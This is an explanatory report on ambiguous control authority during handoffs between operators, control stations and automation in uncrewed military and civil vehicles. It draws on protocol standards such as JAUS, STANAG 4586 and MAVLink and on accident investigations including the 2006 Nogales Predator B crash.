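# Ambiguous Control Authority When Crews and Autonomous Military Systems Hand Over Control

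## What it means to hold and pass control

Armed forces operate aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and weapons in which control passes back and forth between people and automation, and between one group of people and another. Each change is called a transfer of control, or handoff. Many take only seconds. During some handoffs, the people involved lose track of who is in charge, so nobody may be steering, two parties may be steering at once, or an operator may be sending commands to a machine that no longer accepts them.

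In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone is flying towards a border. An operator at one control station (the console from which a crew commands an uncrewed vehicle) is choosing its course, and the mission order assigns the drone to a second station from 14:00. At 14:00:05 the first operator says "you have it" over the radio and turns to her paperwork. Three seconds later the second operator answers "I have it" and enters a left turn. The drone does not turn because he has not pressed the button that gives his station command. He blames the satellite link and waits. He notices the button and presses it at 14:00:50, after the drone has flown for 45 seconds with nobody choosing its course.

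### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

The problem in that story was that four things that should have moved together moved at different times. No component broke, and both operators followed the radio drill.

Control authority is the power to have the vehicle carry out one's commands. The first station kept it until 14:00:50. Ability is the means and skill to do the job, including training, information and time. An operator whose screen has frozen may have authority but lack ability. Responsibility is the duty to do the task and answer for the result, and the mission order assigned it to the second operator at 14:00. Actual control is a repeated cycle of perceiving the situation, choosing an action, carrying it out and observing the result. For 45 seconds, no person controlled the drone's course in this sense.

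People also use "authority" to mean permission. Permission comes from orders, and an operator can have it even when the console isn't working, so it is safer to group permission with responsibility and use "control authority" only for which commands the machine will accept.

A sensible design rule is that nobody should answer for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they can handle. For 50 seconds, the second operator answered for more than they had authority over. Designers sometimes deliberately give people authority over more than they can handle, for instance when an automatic system steps in because the human is too slow but still lets the human override it.

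Responsibility may be the least clear of the four when the aircraft is a drone. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a chapter on human factors in civil drone flying, Hobbs quotes a remote pilot who found it clear who commands a crewed aircraft. With drones, the pilot said, "there are multiple people who have a sense of responsibility for the aircraft", and many of them run to the control station when something needs attention. This is one pilot's impression, and Hobbs adds that nobody yet knows how the extra people affect the crew's coordination.

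### Trading control and sharing it

A drone pilot usually holds control by setting goals for the aircraft's automation and watching it, which is called supervisory control, rather than by steering by hand. Hobbs reports that a command takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft through a nearby ground antenna, and that over a satellite the round trip from command to visible response can take a second or more. An aircraft that needed constant correction from the ground would be very hard to fly with these delays, so nearly all drones carry automation that keeps them stable.

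A person and a machine therefore often work on the same vehicle at once, and they can divide the work in two basic ways. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses definitions that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank gave in 1978. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Control is traded when a pilot switches an autopilot on and off, and shared when a car's steering wheel pushes gently back towards the lane centre while the driver also steers. The steering example is civil, like most of the research here.

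De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists say "shared" when they mean "traded", and definitions in the literature do differ on borderline cases. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists three forms of sharing. In extension, one party adds to the other's capability, as power steering does. In relief, the computer reduces the human's workload. In partitioning, each takes a different part of the job, as when a driver steers and the computer holds the speed. Yet de Winter and colleagues classify speed under adaptive cruise control as traded, because at any moment either the driver or the computer controls it. They also exclude from shared control the computers that keep an aerodynamically unstable fighter in the air, since the pilot could not do that task.

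The dispute mostly goes away if one asks about each function separately. De Winter and colleagues point out that in a car with assisted steering and cruise control, the steering is shared while the speed is traded. In Inagaki's example, an airline crew may steer the aircraft left and right during the climb and leave the vertical path to automation, then hand over both in the cruise and take back either one for the descent. On such a flight, one can say who controls the aircraft's height, but there is no single answer to who controls the aircraft.

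Trading control requires someone or something to decide when control passes and to whom. Inagaki treats the question of who decides as one of the most crucial in the field. A common principle is that the human must remain the final authority, but Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* to argue that safety may require letting the machine start a transfer.

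Missile defence already transfers authority partly by the clock. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes an arrangement in which an operator can override the automation until a critical time limit, after which the defence fires automatically. An operator who misjudges the limit by two seconds can believe they still have a veto after it has lapsed. Barnes and colleagues conclude that where people and software agents share decisions, protocols must specify when the human, the agent or both together have precedence.

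### Kinds of transfer

A transfer from a person to automation can be as plain as engaging an autopilot. Activating a weapon can be one too. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, draws attention to two words in the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that "once activated" can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. His examples include Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming threats. Sailors switch them on and set limits such as the speed and angle of approach, and the gun then finds and fires at whatever fits. The selection of targets has passed to a machine, although the crew still supervises it and can shut it down. (Who answers for the resulting use of force is a separate and harder question.)

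Control can also pass to automation without anyone choosing the moment. When a drone loses the data connection to its control station, known as a lost link, it first continues on its last command. An onboard timer then starts a pre-programmed procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set point. One pilot quoted by Hobbs, tired of the aircraft turning for home during brief outages, set the timer to just short of the whole mission. This saved fuel, but it also delayed the point at which authority would pass to the automation, and anyone who took over the aircraft would have needed to know about the change.

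A transfer of control from automation to a person is a takeover. The automation may request it, the person may seize control, or the automation may disengage. In a silent disengagement, the automation stops controlling something and the crew does not notice.

Only remote operation involves transferring control from one station to another. Hobbs distinguishes three styles of transfer. In a seamless transfer, control switches instantly. In a "make before you break" transfer, the new station connects before the old one disconnects, so for a time the aircraft has, in effect, two cockpits. In a "break before you make" transfer, the old station disconnects first, and for several seconds or longer neither pilot can send a command. Some civil systems still used "break before you make" transfers when Hobbs wrote, although the US Federal Aviation Administration had said in 2013 that it would not accept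 them for future operations in civil airspace.

In a shift handover, one crew replaces another on the same task. If the new crew uses the same console, the vehicle still receives commands from the same station, and its onboard logs may not record that a different person is sending them. The transfer happens entirely in conversation between the crews. A handover can be useful because the new crew may notice existing mistakes. One of Hobbs's pilots recalled a handover that exposed an out-of-date lost-link procedure, which would have flown the aircraft into terrain.

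Moving one vehicle between operators looks similar, except that both operators stay on duty with other vehicles to look after, so neither can give the handoff full attention.

Long missions combine several of these. Hobbs cites a warning by the researcher Tvaryanas that every transfer during a long flight adds to the total risk of a misunderstanding. If each of n transfers has an independent chance p of a misunderstanding, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p of 1% and eight transfers, that is 7.7%.

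Research on holding and passing control is scattered across professions. Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025) reviewed work on handover between levels of automation, with uncrewed aircraft in mind. They read 188 publications in full and kept 52, which came from crewed flight and healthcare as well as from drones.

### A notation for who has control

Three quantities describe most of what goes wrong. For one function of one vehicle at time t, write:

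- A(t) for the party whose commands the vehicle carries out
- R(t) for the party to whom orders or procedures assign control
- B_i(t) for the party that participant i believes is in control

A party can be a person, a crew, a station or an automated system. A(t) can also be nobody, or two parties at once. For an automated participant, B is the value its software has stored for who is in control, and that value can be wrong too. Authority is ambiguous whenever A, R and the Bs do not all match.

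In the drone story R changed at 14:00:00, the first operator's belief at 14:00:05, the second operator's at 14:00:08, and A at 14:00:50. If each quantity changes exactly once, the ambiguity begins with the earliest change and ends with the latest:

T = max(t_A, t_R, t_B1, t_B2) − min(t_A, t_R, t_B1, t_B2) = 50 seconds

For the first five of those seconds, the first operator was still flying the aircraft competently, though slightly past the handover time in the order. The danger came in the 45 seconds after she gave up control.

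As a rough rule, a party exercises control when it has authority and believes that it does. If only operator 1's station has authority, and each operator believes either that 1 has it or that 2 has it, there are four possible combinations of beliefs.

If both operators correctly believe that operator 1 has control, there is no problem. If each believes that they have control themselves, operator 1 flies the aircraft while operator 2's commands have no effect, and operator 2 may start looking for a fault in the link. If each believes that the other has control, nobody acts. If both believe that operator 2 has control, operator 1 does nothing while operator 2 commands an aircraft that does not respond, as in the drone story. This mistake is hard to catch because the operators agree with each other. Asking "do you have it?" only confirms the mistake, so somebody has to check A itself.

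The main failures then come out as follows.

| Failure | State of A, R and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A is nobody, or the party in A does not believe that it has control | Nobody exercises control that somebody should exercise |
| Overlap | A contains two parties, both act, and R names only one | Two sets of commands act on the vehicle and may conflict |
| Unnoticed transfer | A changes and at least one B_i does not | Somebody commands without effect, or fails to act when needed |
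| Correct transfer at a bad time | A, R and every B agree | The new holder lacks the time, information or skill to use the control |

More than one row can apply at once. An unnoticed transfer often produces a gap, and it can also look like a breakdown. On the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* in 2017, the helmsman thought he had lost steering when it had passed to another console. The definition of overlap includes a condition about R because two parties are supposed to act at once in shared control, and having two is a fault only when the procedure calls for one.

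Unnoticed transfers closely resemble what psychologists call mode errors. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does and how it responds to a given command. De Winter and colleagues quote a definition of a mode error as an action that suits one mode when the device is in another. Displaying the current mode or commanding station helps B match A. The 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted by Barnes and colleagues, has a similar requirement for traceable feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Over a data link, however, even a perfect display shows A as it was when the signal left the vehicle.

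The bad-time row shows the limit of the notation, which is that A, R and B leave out ability. Inagaki describes airline pilots who have set up an automatic landing on one runway when a strong wind forces the controller to send them to another, which has no equipment for automatic landings. They must fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. Everybody knows who is flying, and the only difficulty is whether the pilots are able to do it. A trial therefore has to measure ability separately.

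### Why separate tests miss the disagreement

Developers commonly test the automation against its specification, and train and test the operators against their manual. Both tests are necessary, but a system can pass both and still fail at the handoff, because the disagreement depends on how A, R and B relate and neither test measures all three.

Suppose, in another invented case, that a drone's software returns authority to the old station if the new one sends no command within ten seconds. The software does this every time, as its specification requires. The manual tells operators that the aircraft is theirs once they press "accept", and in the classroom they all answer accordingly. An operator presses "accept", studies the map for fifteen seconds, and sends a command to an aircraft that has already gone back to its former station. This happens even though the software met its specification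 and the operator followed the manual. R is in a mission order that perhaps neither test team has read.

More data from separate tests would not establish how often both problems occur in the same handoff. Suppose control returns to the old station in 5% of handoffs in bench tests driven by recorded command timings, and operators miss a change on the status display 5% of the time in simulator sessions. If the two events are independent, they coincide in 0.25% of handoffs. But separate tests cannot establish independence, and the same figures are compatible with any rate from 0% to 5%. There is some reason to fear a rate near the upper end, because an operator is least likely to look at the status display when he is busy, which is also when his first command is delayed.

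Engineers can find part of the problem through analysis if they examine the system and the operator's mental model of it together. Rushby (2002), in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, described each as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A model checker, a program that searches such descriptions automatically, then finds scenarios in which the two diverge. Applied to the invented drone, the method should reveal the ten-second rule before anyone flies. However, an analyst has to postulate the mental model, and real operators forget parts of the manual and make up their own rules. A model checker also doesn't estimate how often a tired crew will encounter the scenarios it finds. Estimating that requires a human-in-the-loop trial, in which real operators work with the real or simulated system while somebody records A, R and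 B on the same clock.

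## How a vehicle decides whose commands to obey

An uncrewed vehicle can decide whose commands to obey using a single stored address. When a command arrives, software compares the sender's address with the stored one and discards the command if they differ. Transferring control between stations then means changing the stored address, and several published standards set rules for who may change it.

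JAUS, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, covers uncrewed vehicles of all kinds. Its access control rules are in SAE International's *AS5710A JAUS Core Service Set*, which SAE reaffirmed in April 2015. STANAG 4586 is NATO's standard for the interface between drones and control stations. The details of it below come from a draft of Edition 3. Some may have changed, since the final text of that edition, NATO (2012), is no longer active and the newest edition dates from April 2017. MAVLink is an open protocol common on small drones, and its developers have been replacing its operator-control messages. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems*, a paper from an EU-funded project, described the lack of a NATO control standard for unmanned systems in all domains as a major gap.

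### Request, grant and refusal

JAUS has the simplest rules. Each station has an authority code, in effect a rank, and the vehicle's software has a default code that sets the minimum rank for taking control. OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, which reproduces the standard's state table, gives these cases:

| Who has control now | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A station at or above the minimum rank requests control | The software grants it and stores the station's address and rank |
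| Nobody | A station below the minimum rank requests control | Refusal for insufficient authority |
| Station X | A station that outranks X requests control | The software grants it and notifies X |
| Station X | A station of equal or lower rank requests control | Refusal for insufficient authority |
| Station X | X requests control again | X keeps control and its timer restarts |
| Station X | X releases control, or its timer runs out | Nobody has control |

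Suppose a station called North, with rank 100, is driving a ground robot. Another station, South, also has rank 100, so its request for control fails because the current holder wins ties. The company commander's tablet has rank 200, so it can pre-empt North, taking control immediately and without North's consent, even if the robot is halfway through a turn.

The software notifies North, but the state table has no step in which North confirms receipt. If the message is lost, North's operator keeps steering a robot that no longer responds to him. According to OpenJAUS's *RejectControl*, the message has a single field with two possible values, one for "control released" and one for a release that the software could not process. North can learn from it that it has lost control, but needs a separate query to find out who has it.

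One sentence in the standard can also be read two ways. As OpenJAUS's *HTML JAUS Reference* reproduces it, the software executes only the controlling station's commands and ignores all others "unless from a client with higher authority". Taken literally, the exception might let the commander's tablet steer the robot without first requesting control, while North is still the registered controller, which would be an overlap. Two manufacturers could both follow the standard and build robots that respond differently, so this case is worth testing.

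The OpenJAUS extension *EnhancedAccessControl* offers a gentler procedure, in which a request for a handoff joins a queue and the answer can be yes, no or wait. The request also has room for a written explanation (OpenJAUS, *RequestHandoff*, 2019), so North's operator could learn why someone wants the robot before losing it.

### Override and rank

NATO's draft has no ranks in its request message. A station marks each message as an ordinary request, an override, a release or a broadcast to find out what is available. If another station already has control, the software must refuse an ordinary request and grant an override. The draft leaves others to decide who may use the override, either in orders or in the software's list of authorised stations.

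Under the draft, an override displaces the current controller only if that controller is not also asserting override. If both assert it, the station already in control keeps the aircraft regardless of seniority, whereas under JAUS the senior station would get control. A crew trained on one system could therefore misjudge who has control under the other.

The NATO draft also lets stations share control of a vehicle. One station can fly the aircraft while another operates its camera, and the station flying the aircraft can reclaim the camera by asking for it. The draft allows, but does not require, stations to listen to all the vehicle's replies, including those addressed to others, to keep track of who controls what. This would help each operator's belief match A. The draft also states that it does not cover operators' proficiency or define how forces should operate together. It sets rules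 for A and leaves R and the Bs to its users.

With MAVLink's older messages, a station requests control by sending a password. If the password is right, the vehicle grants the request unless it is already under control, in which case it refuses and gives that reason. The newer messages let the current controller choose whether other stations can take over automatically or must wait for permission, and the vehicle broadcasts about once a second which station is in control. Repeating the broadcast is a good remedy for lost notifications, because a station that misses one can receive the next about a second later.

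Developers still disagree about how much the controller should control. In *Multi GCS update*, Davidsastresas (2026) proposed adding the new messages to QGroundControl, a popular control-station program. One primary station would have exclusive manual control, while secondary stations could still send other commands and missions. He tested this in simulation with four copies of the program. This design would stop two people from using the joysticks at once, but apparently would not stop a secondary station from sending a new route while the primary is flying. In *development.xml*, a proposal to bring the messages into the ArduPilot autopilot software, another developer, peterbarker, was not sure the messages were fit for purpose. He argued that only one station at a time should be able to stream position commands.

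Ranks and overrides do little good if a station can use a false identity. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025) describes a design in which commanders, stations and vehicles hold ranked digital credentials. Both ends of a connection must prove their identities, each message carries a code that reveals tampering, and a separate protocol handles handover between stations.

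### An engine command that nobody intended

Checking who sent a command does not establish that anyone meant to send it. On the Army's Shadow drone, for example, a stale engine-kill command caused the trouble.

On 23 June 2025, a US Navy test off California ended early after an uncrewed boat capsized the support boat towing it out of the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. A spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the uncrewed boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It then accelerated past the support boat. Rescuers recovered the support boat's operator, who declined medical attention, and the test team stopped work to review safety. NAVWAR did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or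 a technical fault had produced the engine command.

Four unnamed people told Reuters that BlackSea Technologies made the drone. One person with direct knowledge, also unnamed, blamed software failures and human error for both this accident and a collision between two drone boats some weeks later. The failures included breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomous software. The Navy and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a "human participant", which goes further than the Navy's statement.

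The accident is relevant because the boat was still carrying out engine commands while under tow. It would be wrong to count it as a failed handoff, since none of these accounts mentions a transfer of control. Whoever or whatever sent the engine command had control authority in the sense used here, at a time when presumably no person or system should have had authority over the engine. A rule that blocked engine commands during a tow would have stopped the command whether it came from a slip of the hand or a software fault.

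### Releasing first or acquiring first

When two stations cooperate on a transfer, the old station can release control before the new one takes it ("break before you make"), which risks a gap when neither has control, or afterward ("make before you break"), which risks an overlap when both do. The length of the gap or overlap depends on the link and the operators.

Suppose messages take half a second each way and the operators need three seconds to speak to each other. The old station's release reaches the aircraft at time zero. The aircraft's confirmation reaches the old station at 0.5 seconds, the operators finish talking at 3.5, and the new station's request reaches the aircraft at 4.0. Nobody can command the aircraft for those four seconds, during which it travels 240 metres at 60 m/s. If the new station's request is lost, the gap lasts until someone tries again.

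If the order is reversed, the aircraft starts accepting the new station's commands at time zero, and the old station's release arrives four seconds later. In between, the aircraft accepts commands from both stations. If one operator commands a climb and the other a descent, the aircraft may follow whichever command arrived last. If the release message is lost, the overlap lasts longer.

A gap in control is usually better when the aircraft can safely fly straight for a few seconds, and an overlap is better when it needs constant attention. Sometimes the hardware determines which is used. The NATO draft has special messages for aircraft whose only data-link terminal is directional, because an antenna pointing at one station may have to turn away before it can connect to another.

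JAUS pre-emption overwrites one stored address with another, so the vehicle need never have two controllers or none. The old station still takes at least half a second to detect the change, and until then its operator wrongly believes it is in control. The method also requires the vehicle to have a single record of who is in control, because two onboard components with different records could obey different stations. With MAVLink's newer messages, integrators are responsible for ensuring that there is only one record.

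### Why both stations cannot be certain

If the link can lose any message, no finite number of confirmations is enough to fix the remaining disagreement. This holds even if the old station confirms that it has stopped, the new station confirms that it received that message, and so on.

Computer scientists explain this with the example of two generals on opposite sides of an enemy valley. They win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn, but he won't attack without a reply. The second general replies, but he doesn't know whether his reply arrived, so he waits for an acknowledgement. The first general then doesn't know whether his acknowledgement arrived.

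The proof works by removing messages. Suppose some exchange guarantees that the old station gives up control if and only if the new station takes it, whichever messages get lost. Of all such exchanges, take one with the fewest messages.

1. The sender of the last message gets no answer to it, so it does the same thing whether or not the message arrives.
2. The guarantee requires the two stations to match, so the receiver must also do the same thing whether or not the message arrives.
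3. The last message therefore makes no difference, and a shorter exchange would work. This contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.

The only way out is an exchange with no messages at all, in which case the stations would have to switch without communicating.

The argument rules out certainty, but a high probability is still possible. If each copy of a message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, all ten copies will be lost on average once in ten billion attempts. The vehicle itself still has a definite A. Designers have to decide how the stations should behave while they are unsure, and how long that uncertainty can last.

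### Control with an expiry date

Vehicles commonly grant control as a lease, which lapses after a fixed time, without any further message, unless the station renews it. The JAUS timer works this way. OpenJAUS's *ReportTimeout* (2019) specifies a whole number of seconds in one byte, which allows leases from 1 to 255 seconds, and a value of zero switches expiry off. With expiry off, a station that has lost its link remains the controller until a higher-ranked one displaces it.

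A lease of L seconds prevents two stations of equal rank from commanding a vehicle at the same time. The old station sends a renewal at time s and starts counting. The vehicle receives the renewal after a delay d and starts its own count. If no later renewal gets through, the old station stops commanding at s + L, and the vehicle won't accept the new station until s + d + L. The old station therefore always stops first, and the two stations don't need to communicate with each other.

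A lease can leave a vehicle without a working controller when the link fails. Suppose an aircraft flying at 60 m/s has a 5-second lease, and the link fails just after it accepts a renewal. The old station's commands can no longer reach the aircraft, but its address is still stored there, so no equal-ranked station can take over until the lease expires. The aircraft travels 5 × 60 = 300 metres in that time. If the second operator then needs four seconds to notice and obtain control, the aircraft travels 540 metres in total without a controller. With the longest JAUS lease, it would travel 15.3 kilometres before control lapsed.

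Shorter leases reduce the gap but lapse by accident more often. Suppose a station sends one renewal per second, each with an independent 10% chance of loss, and a renewal that arrives exactly on the deadline counts. A 5-second lease lapses after five losses in a row, on average about once every 31 hours. A 2-second lease lapses after two in a row, about once every two minutes. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for instance when a banking aircraft's wing blocks its antenna, so the 5-second lease would probably lapse more often than that.

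Leases also work only if the clocks run at nearly the same rate, though they need not show the same time of day. If the old station's clock runs 1% slow, its 5 seconds last about 5.05, and with a very short delay d it could still be commanding after the vehicle has started accepting someone else's commands. Having the station stop at 4.9 seconds would solve that. No small margin covers a console that freezes for ten seconds and then resumes its count, so the vehicle should go on checking every sender, whatever the station's clock shows. It could also reject old commands by their time stamps, which NATO's draft includes in its messages to the millisecond, but this requires clocks that agree on the time of day.

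A higher-ranked station can take control before the current lease expires. The lease is still useful in that case, because a displaced station whose renewals go unconfirmed can conclude within L seconds that it may have lost control. This limits how long its operator can wrongly assume they still have control.

### When the ground station fails and the link does not

Once control has lapsed, the vehicle follows its lost-link procedure. It is still not under human control, but other people can predict where it will be.

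A civil drone had such a gap on 14 February 2025. AAIB (2025), a bulletin of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes how the ground station of a Tekever AR5 flying from Lydd Airport lost mains power. The operating company believes that unplugging a laptop tripped the supply to the backup battery unit. Resetting a circuit breaker would have restored power, but staff connected a petrol generator instead. The unit still registered no input and had less than six minutes of battery left, so they fetched another from a neighbouring station. Swapping the plugs was slow because nobody had labelled what each one powered. Staff regained limited emergency control 18 minutes after the first alarm and landed the aircraft normally. The gap in control was shorter than 18 minutes because the station ran on its battery at first.

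The aircraft could return to base by itself after losing its link, but it didn't because it was still receiving a "heartbeat", a regular signal showing that the communications link was working, even though the control systems behind the link were not. It therefore circled in a holding pattern, as its settings required, and would have continued until the heartbeat stopped or the crew restored communications. The crew had made an urgency call, and air traffic controllers could see the aircraft throughout because its transponder was working.

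Two years earlier, another AR5 actually lost its link over the English Channel for several minutes because of a faulty satellite antenna. According to the AAIB, it too held its position until the link came back. Both holding patterns worked, but in 2025 the aircraft was in effect monitoring the wrong thing. A heartbeat from a radio modem shows that the modem has power. A lease has the same weakness if the modem renews it, so the software that sends commands should renew it instead. Even that would not reveal whether the operator had fallen asleep. Requiring a button press every few seconds would reveal it, but operators would find that hard to bear on a twenty-hour flight.

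### A transfer over 20 kilometres

Militaries are extending these transfers to smaller and more distant stations. In September 2026, in Grand Prairie, Texas, people more than 20 kilometres from the main test team took control of Airbus's MQ-72C, an uncrewed helicopter intended to carry supplies for the US Marine Corps. They commanded a series of autonomous behaviours, then returned control to the primary ground station. Airbus and its partners had added a portable control tablet to the system for this test.

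This account comes from the company's own press release, which Seapower published as *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). The release reports a success but doesn't give the number of transfers, how long each took, or whether the helicopter was ever without a controller. It also doesn't mention what would have happened if the link had failed halfway through a transfer. Even if 20 transfers in a row had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

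## Transfers between control stations whose settings do not match

A vehicle that accepts a new control station usually starts carrying out that station's commands at once, including some the new operator may never have meant to give. A console lever typically transmits its position repeatedly, even when nobody is touching it. Software may also hold an old command that never got through. If the new station's levers, switches or stored commands differ from the old station's, the vehicle's behaviour changes at the moment of transfer.

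Suppose the old station's throttle is at 70% and the new station's is at 20%. The engine drops to 20% as soon as control passes. A has moved to the correct station, R names that station, and both operators are right about who has control. Asking "who has the aircraft?" doesn't reveal the problem, because the new operator is wrong only about the throttle setting he is commanding.

### The lever at Nogales

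A Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, at about 03:50 on 25 April 2006 because the settings of its control stations did not match during a transfer of control. It came down within 100 yards of a house and injured nobody. The US Air Force flies the same type as the MQ-9, but this one belonged to a civil agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and its pilots worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics.

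The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Both consoles had the same levers because crews could move the pilot's job from one to the other. The condition lever had two unrelated functions.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
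|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so the consoles' settings normally did not match. A pilot who switched consoles without moving the lever would stop the engine.

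The consoles' screens had already frozen twice that day before takeoff. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles on advice from the manufacturer's support staff, and the problem went away. The NTSB objected in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, that such a swap may simply move an unresolved fault to the backup console.

The accident pilot began his second stint of the night at 03:00. He had flown the Predator B for 27 hours and the older Predator A, whose console had no condition lever to match between stations, for 519. He had not completed five training events, including ground and in-air handover procedures. A CBP trainee had verbally approved him on condition that an instructor was physically present in the control station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp.

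Soon afterwards a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The pilot told the agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the control station. The checklist for switching had five numbered items:

1. Turn on the stability augmentation system.
2. Set the ignition to "hot".
3. Match the stop and feather control, which is the condition lever.
4. Match the speed lever.
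5. Match the power lever.

The checklist also called for pilots in both seats. The pilot later said that he was in a "hurry" and did not use it. He said he had checked the ignition and the stability system but had not matched the levers, a step that would have kept the engine running.

Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57. An engine-out warning appeared on a display four seconds later, and the station lost all data from the aircraft at 03:35:03. The crew therefore had 122 seconds to see the warning and push the lever forward.

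The pilot and the technician didn't recognise that the engine had stopped. The station used one tone for every kind of fault, and the technician thought it meant that the satellite link had dropped. The head-up display on the camera console was not showing engine data, and another display listed the engine warning among others without ranking them by urgency. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. Recorded data later showed that it was working, and the NTSB concluded that a quick diagnosis should have let him restart the engine.

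Instead, the pilot and technician cut the data link on purpose so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course. This would have made sense if the ground station had failed, but the aircraft had no engine power to climb. To save its battery, it was shutting down equipment, including the satellite link that its automatic ignition needed. It glided for about 15 more minutes. The instructor reached the control station soon after the link went down and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the aircraft was too low for the station's antenna to reach.

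### A pilot's error or a designer's

The NTSB gave the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable causes. It listed the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors. A log in the control station recorded 16 lockups since 12 December 2005, or about one every eight days. Staff treated them as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. Switching consoles was the approved response to this recurring fault, so the safety of the switch shouldn't have depended on the pilot remembering to set a lever.

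In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues put more weight on the design and the organisations involved. They classify the accident as mode confusion because the same lever position had different effects in camera mode and pilot mode. They argue that designers should plan for operator mistakes. The NTSB partly agrees, writing in its letter that the lever's dual function can create an unsafe condition.

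The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP. It asked CBP to have General Atomics modify the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns, but did not specify how. It also wanted distinct warnings ranked by urgency, a way to restart the engine without the line-of-sight link, an explanation for the lockups, better emergency training and a backup pilot within reach. The other five recommendations went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One, in the NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007), would require operators of uncrewed aircraft to report, within 30 days, every malfunction that affects safety. Such a rule might have helped at Nogales, because a closely related aircraft had lost engine power in the same way 21 months earlier.

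### Other drones, other settings

That aircraft was an Altair, a derivative of the Predator B, on a test flight in July 2004. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), an FAA study published in the month of the Nogales crash, describes the incident. The left console malfunctioned and the crew changed to the right one, which took long enough for the aircraft to enter its lost-link mode. As the right console came online, the engine stopped, apparently because a fuel control switch there was in the wrong position. This pilot used a checklist to restart the engine and climbed back to the original altitude.

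Two accidents with the Army's Hunter drone followed transfers of control. At the time, an external pilot handled takeoff and landing, watching the Hunter from the ground and steering with a hand-held control box. An internal pilot at a console flew the rest of the flight by setting heading, speed and height on dials for the autopilot to follow. In the first accident, a maintenance worker had turned the autopilot off and forgotten to turn it back on. The external pilot did not need it for takeoff, so he did not notice that it was off. He then handed the aircraft to the internal pilot, whose controls depended on the autopilot. The internal pilot did not expect it to be off and failed to see that the aircraft was descending, and it crashed. In the second accident, one external pilot was handing over to another during training. The receiving pilot skipped some of the checks on his control box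 and missed a switch in the wrong position.

In an accident involving two of the Army's Shadow drones, the mismatch was a command still queued at the ground station. One Shadow was damaged when its automatic landing failed, and the crew sent a command to kill its engine. The damaged antenna never received the command, so the station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgement. The same station then took control of a second Shadow as it approached to land. The second aircraft received the pending command, its engine stopped, and it crashed. Investigators attributed the accident to the crew skipping checklist items before the transfer and to a display that did not clearly show the command was still pending.

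Williams also includes the Helios, a civil research aircraft that broke up in turbulence in 2003. About ten minutes earlier, its pilot was becoming overloaded, and the handover procedure was one of the demands on his attention. No settings were mismatched, but the case is relevant because most remedies for mismatches give the crew more to do during a handoff.

Williams finds a "lack of awareness of system settings on the part of the receiving crew" in most of these accidents. He attributes it sometimes to skipped checklists and sometimes to poor displays. His cases are a selection of accidents, and he does not count successful transfers, so they show how mismatches cause crashes but not how often.

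### Throttles set up for the wrong aircraft

In later Air Force accidents, comparing lever positions would not have revealed the mismatch. Some Air Force ground stations can fly either the MQ-1, the smaller Predator, or the MQ-9, but technicians have to reconfigure the controls when switching between them. In December 2012, a station in Nevada was switched from one aircraft to the other with its throttle set up incorrectly. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash that followed found that, with this setup, any throttle position except fully forward could command reverse thrust. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper* notes that one pilot had inspected the station before the flight and another flew the mission. The first did not complete his checklist, and the second did not run the console configuration checks before he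 gained control.

The fault stayed hidden while the autopilot held altitude. When the pilot turned altitude hold off, the engine went into reverse thrust. He thought the engine was failing and headed for home, but let the aircraft slow down until it stalled. It crashed less than a minute after the link dropped, at a cost of $9.6 million. A receiving crew can't conclude that its settings are right just because it sees nothing unusual in the first minutes of control.

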